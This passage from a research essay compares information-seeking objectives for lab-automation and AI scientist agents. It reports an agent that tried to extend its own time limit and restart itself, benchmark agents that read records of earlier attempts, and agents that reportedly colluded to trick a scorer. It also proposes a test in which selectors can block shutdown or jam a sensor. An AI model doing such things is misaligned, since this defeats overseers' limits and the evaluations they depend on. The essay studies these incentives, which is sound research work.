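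*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) reports that materials researchers have widely adopted a rule called expected improvement. The rule picks the experiment whose result would beat the best one so far by the most on average, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. Recipe A is certain to yield 71%, and recipe B is equally likely to yield 60% or 71%. The expected improvement is 1 percentage point for A and half a point for B, so the laboratory runs A, even though it would learn nothing from A and 1 bit of information from B.

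Some rules do measure information. Entropy search, for example, picks the experiment that should most reduce uncertainty about which recipe is best. Wakabayashi and Otsuka say that materials research has used such rules mainly for special problems, such as learning which designs are feasible. Other laboratories want to predict the whole range of outcomes. A system called BATCHIE chose tests of drug combinations to learn how cells respond to them. In a screen with 206 drugs and 16 cell lines, it made useful predictions after running about 4% of the possible experiments.

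*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes a one-step rule that combines these aims. It adds the expected information from the next experiment to the expected usefulness of the result, and subtracts penalties for cost and risk.

A few methods do plan ahead. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) proposes one for work such as developing a material, which can involve making a sample, scanning it cheaply and then putting it through an expensive test. In such methods, the result of a cheap measurement determines whether a sample goes on to the expensive test. This gives the algorithm an incentive to take preparatory steps, but those steps serve the final product. Wakabayashi and Otsuka say the use of these methods in materials laboratories is still relatively limited.

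They also discuss equipment that drifts, like the assay in the eight-batch example. A laboratory may need to repeat a reference experiment to find out whether old and new results are still comparable. Expected improvement gives a low score to repeating a mediocre recipe, because the result is unlikely to beat the best one so far.

An algorithm may avoid failures for reasons other than protecting its campaign. One method gives a failed synthesis the worst score recorded so far, which steers the search away from similar recipes. Researchers used it to grow films of a magnetic oxide and, within 35 runs, reached the highest quality reported for films of that type. The algorithm avoided failures because they scored badly, and it would have done so even if they had no effect on later experiments.

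### Agents built on language models

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes what current AI scientists have in common. These systems search the literature, run code and other tools, divide work among several agents, criticize and revise their own proposals, and keep notes. A minority also control laboratory hardware. In the prominent successes Bisht and colleagues discuss, people still specified the problem, provided the data and decided what would count as success.

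Some systems have gaining information as an explicit objective, including the rule that used Ibis0's predictions to choose biology experiments and the language models that Kriz and colleagues trained to gain information over multiple steps. More often, an agent seeks information because it helps with some other task.

### Albert's invented worlds

In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) tested an agent called Albert at ARIA, a British research funding agency. In Albert, a language model plays several roles. A "Theorist" proposes hypotheses and experiments, a "Director" chooses the most useful hypothesis to test, and a "Technician" runs the experiment. The Director can end the campaign when it judges the theory complete. Otherwise the run lasts up to 24 hours, and the Director then submits its best theory.

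The researchers placed Albert in five simulated worlds, each with about five invented rules that differ from those on Earth. They counted the rules it identified exactly, using the best of three attempts in each world. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world, and with Gemini 3.5 Flash it found two. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, Albert found at most three rules per world with either model.

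Some of Albert's instruments act on the world without measuring anything, so Albert could prepare an experiment before running it. But the score depends only on the final theory, so it does not show how much Albert prepared or why.

Another test comes closer to offering a choice about equipment. Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material. The first 15 experiments didn't affect its score, but each later one lowered it. In some versions Albert could also write and run programs, each of which counted as one experiment. Writing a program that searches for good mixtures is a little like building the instrument in the four-switch laboratory.

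Rowstron and Chadha found that simply having this option helped surprisingly little. Models also differed greatly in how they used it. GPT-5.4 tended to write small scripts and ran about 35 experiments on average, while Gemini 3.1 often wrote large search programs and ran about 159. Gemini's materials were the best on average, but it used many more experiments to find them. Both models had the same scoring rule, so differences in how much effort a system puts into tools need not come from its objective.

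*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026, second version) reports that agents in early runs could sometimes see the records of previous attempts, and some tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules. The report calls this smart behavior in an underspecified environment, although it spoils the comparison between runs. An agent that maximizes information over a whole campaign would also have a reason to read the records, because they are evidence about the rules. So would an agent that looks only one step ahead, because reading them is informative immediately. We therefore can't infer from this behavior which objective an agent has or how far ahead it plans.

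### Comparing models with human experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments in AI research. Its eight tasks covered areas such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them on a single GPU, the type of chip used to train AI models. Each attempt was limited to 40 GPU hours, and the goal was to score as high as possible on hidden test data.

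They also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with GPU time as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models do less well at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to compare pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 matched the preferences of experienced researchers 60% of the time, while humans agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

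TasteVal contains clear examples of preparation. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring formula and the data that models normally use to check their progress. Both models they tested then built their own evaluation sets in almost every run. An evaluation set makes the results of later experiments more informative, though it doesn't improve a submission by itself. The quality of these sets varied. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly took its sets from its own training data, and they often predicted the hidden score poorly.

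Human experts sometimes prepared better than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts behind the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

The models prepared without any reward for information, because they needed information to get a good score. Preparation alone is therefore weak evidence of an information objective. Seeking information and seeking a high score lead to different choices near the end of a campaign. With one experiment left, a model seeking a high score gains nothing from a result that can't change its submission, while an information maximizer would still run an experiment to get that result.

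TasteVal does not test the other incentives. A model could not obtain a second GPU, extend its budget or access the hidden test data, and the rules required it to keep working until the budget ran out. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the four leading models, but they attribute the low rate of cheating partly to prompts and tasks designed to prevent it.

### An agent that edited its own time limit

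In 2024 Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, an agent that proposes machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper about the results. Sakana reported that when one experiment ran past a two-hour limit, the agent tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another case, the agent edited a program so that it would restart itself. Some commentators saw these as real examples of an AI system seeking resources and copying itself.

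The released code and logs support a milder account. The published screenshots match none of the released logs and seem to come from an earlier version of the system. The edited time limit resembles timing code in the experiment script, which the agent was supposed to edit. In the released version, a separate program enforces the limit. No one has shown that a rule told the agent to leave the limit alone. The restart apparently came from a misreading of the instructions, which mentioned a command that would run after each change. The agent wrote code that ran this command itself.

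Even if the more worrying account is right, the incident would not show the effect of a campaign-level information objective. The agent was trying to finish an experiment and write a paper, and an agent with almost any goal has a reason to let its program finish. A one-step selector would have the same reason if the limit stopped the current experiment before it produced a result.

### Agents that tried to trick their scorer

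Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents worked together during an evaluation in July 2026 to trick the scorer into accepting cheats.

Tricking a scorer can help any agent that is trying to get a high score, but it would give a selector that is trying to identify a contaminated batch no information about the batch. We would also need to know how the same system behaves under a different objective before we could attribute its behavior in either incident to its objective.

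### The missing experiment

A direct test would train two copies of the same model in the same simulated laboratory, one as a one-step selector and the other as a campaign-level selector. The laboratory would offer optional equipment, spare supplies, a way to prevent shutdown and a sensor that the selector could alter.

Earlier experiments contain parts of this design. Shen and Huan compared one-step and campaign policies, but their vehicle could only move. Kriz and colleagues varied how far into the future a language model's information reward extended, but gave the model no way to change the world. The MONA agents could block a camera, but were rewarded with points instead of information. Burda and colleagues' curiosity-driven agents avoided dying in games, but the games restarted after each death. None of these experiments combines an information reward with a permanent shutdown and an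 alterable sensor.

Suppose the target is a hundred hidden switches and the selector can read one per step. The simulation could offer these options:

- The selector can spend a step building the three-switch instrument described earlier.
- Each reading uses a dose of reagent. The laboratory starts with two doses, and a trip to the storeroom takes one step and brings five more.
- The selector can spend a step securing the campaign against a 10% risk of shutdown per step, as in the earlier example.

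The sensor option uses the earlier single-batch example, in which the assay is wrong one time in ten. The selector can spend a step jamming the sensor so that it always reads positive. The table shows each selector's best choice if the laboratory offers one option at a time.

| Option | One-step selector | Campaign-level selector |
|---|---|---|
| Build the instrument | Never | With at least two steps left |
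| Fetch reagent | Not while it has a dose | Two trips in ten steps |
| Remove the risk of shutdown | Never | With at least six steps left |
| Jam the sensor, if the reward ignores the jam | Never | With at least three steps left |
| Jam the sensor, if the reward accounts for it | Never | Never |

The supplies would help distinguish a selector that seeks information from one that seeks resources. Two trips for reagent leave eight steps for reading switches and yield 8 bits. One trip yields 7 bits because the reagent runs out, and three trips yield 7 because too few steps remain. If only six switches were unread, one trip would be enough. If each trip also carried a small penalty, a selector that kept fetching reagent after that would be doing so for some reason other than its objective.

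The jammed sensor tests whether a selector exploits a faulty reward. With three steps left, jamming the sensor and then taking two readings records 0.90 bits, slightly more than the 0.86 bits that three tests with the sensor unjammed yield on average. Once the reward accounts for the jam, neither selector should jam the sensor.

Researchers could vary the number of steps left and see whether each selector changes its behavior at the predicted point. They could also vary the source of the shutdown risk, using a failing pump in some campaigns and a technician's switch in others. Because the information objective does not distinguish between these risks, if a selector removed one more readily than the other, the difference would have to come from something else, such as the text a language model was first trained on. Testing both language models and small networks trained from scratch would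 help check whether that text is the cause.

A third copy, rewarded only for its final answer, would show how much of the behavior comes from pursuing any good result. Each campaign should start in a fresh laboratory. Researchers should not replace weak selectors with copies of successful ones, because Krueger and colleagues found that such copying can favor long-term behavior even when the score covers only one step.
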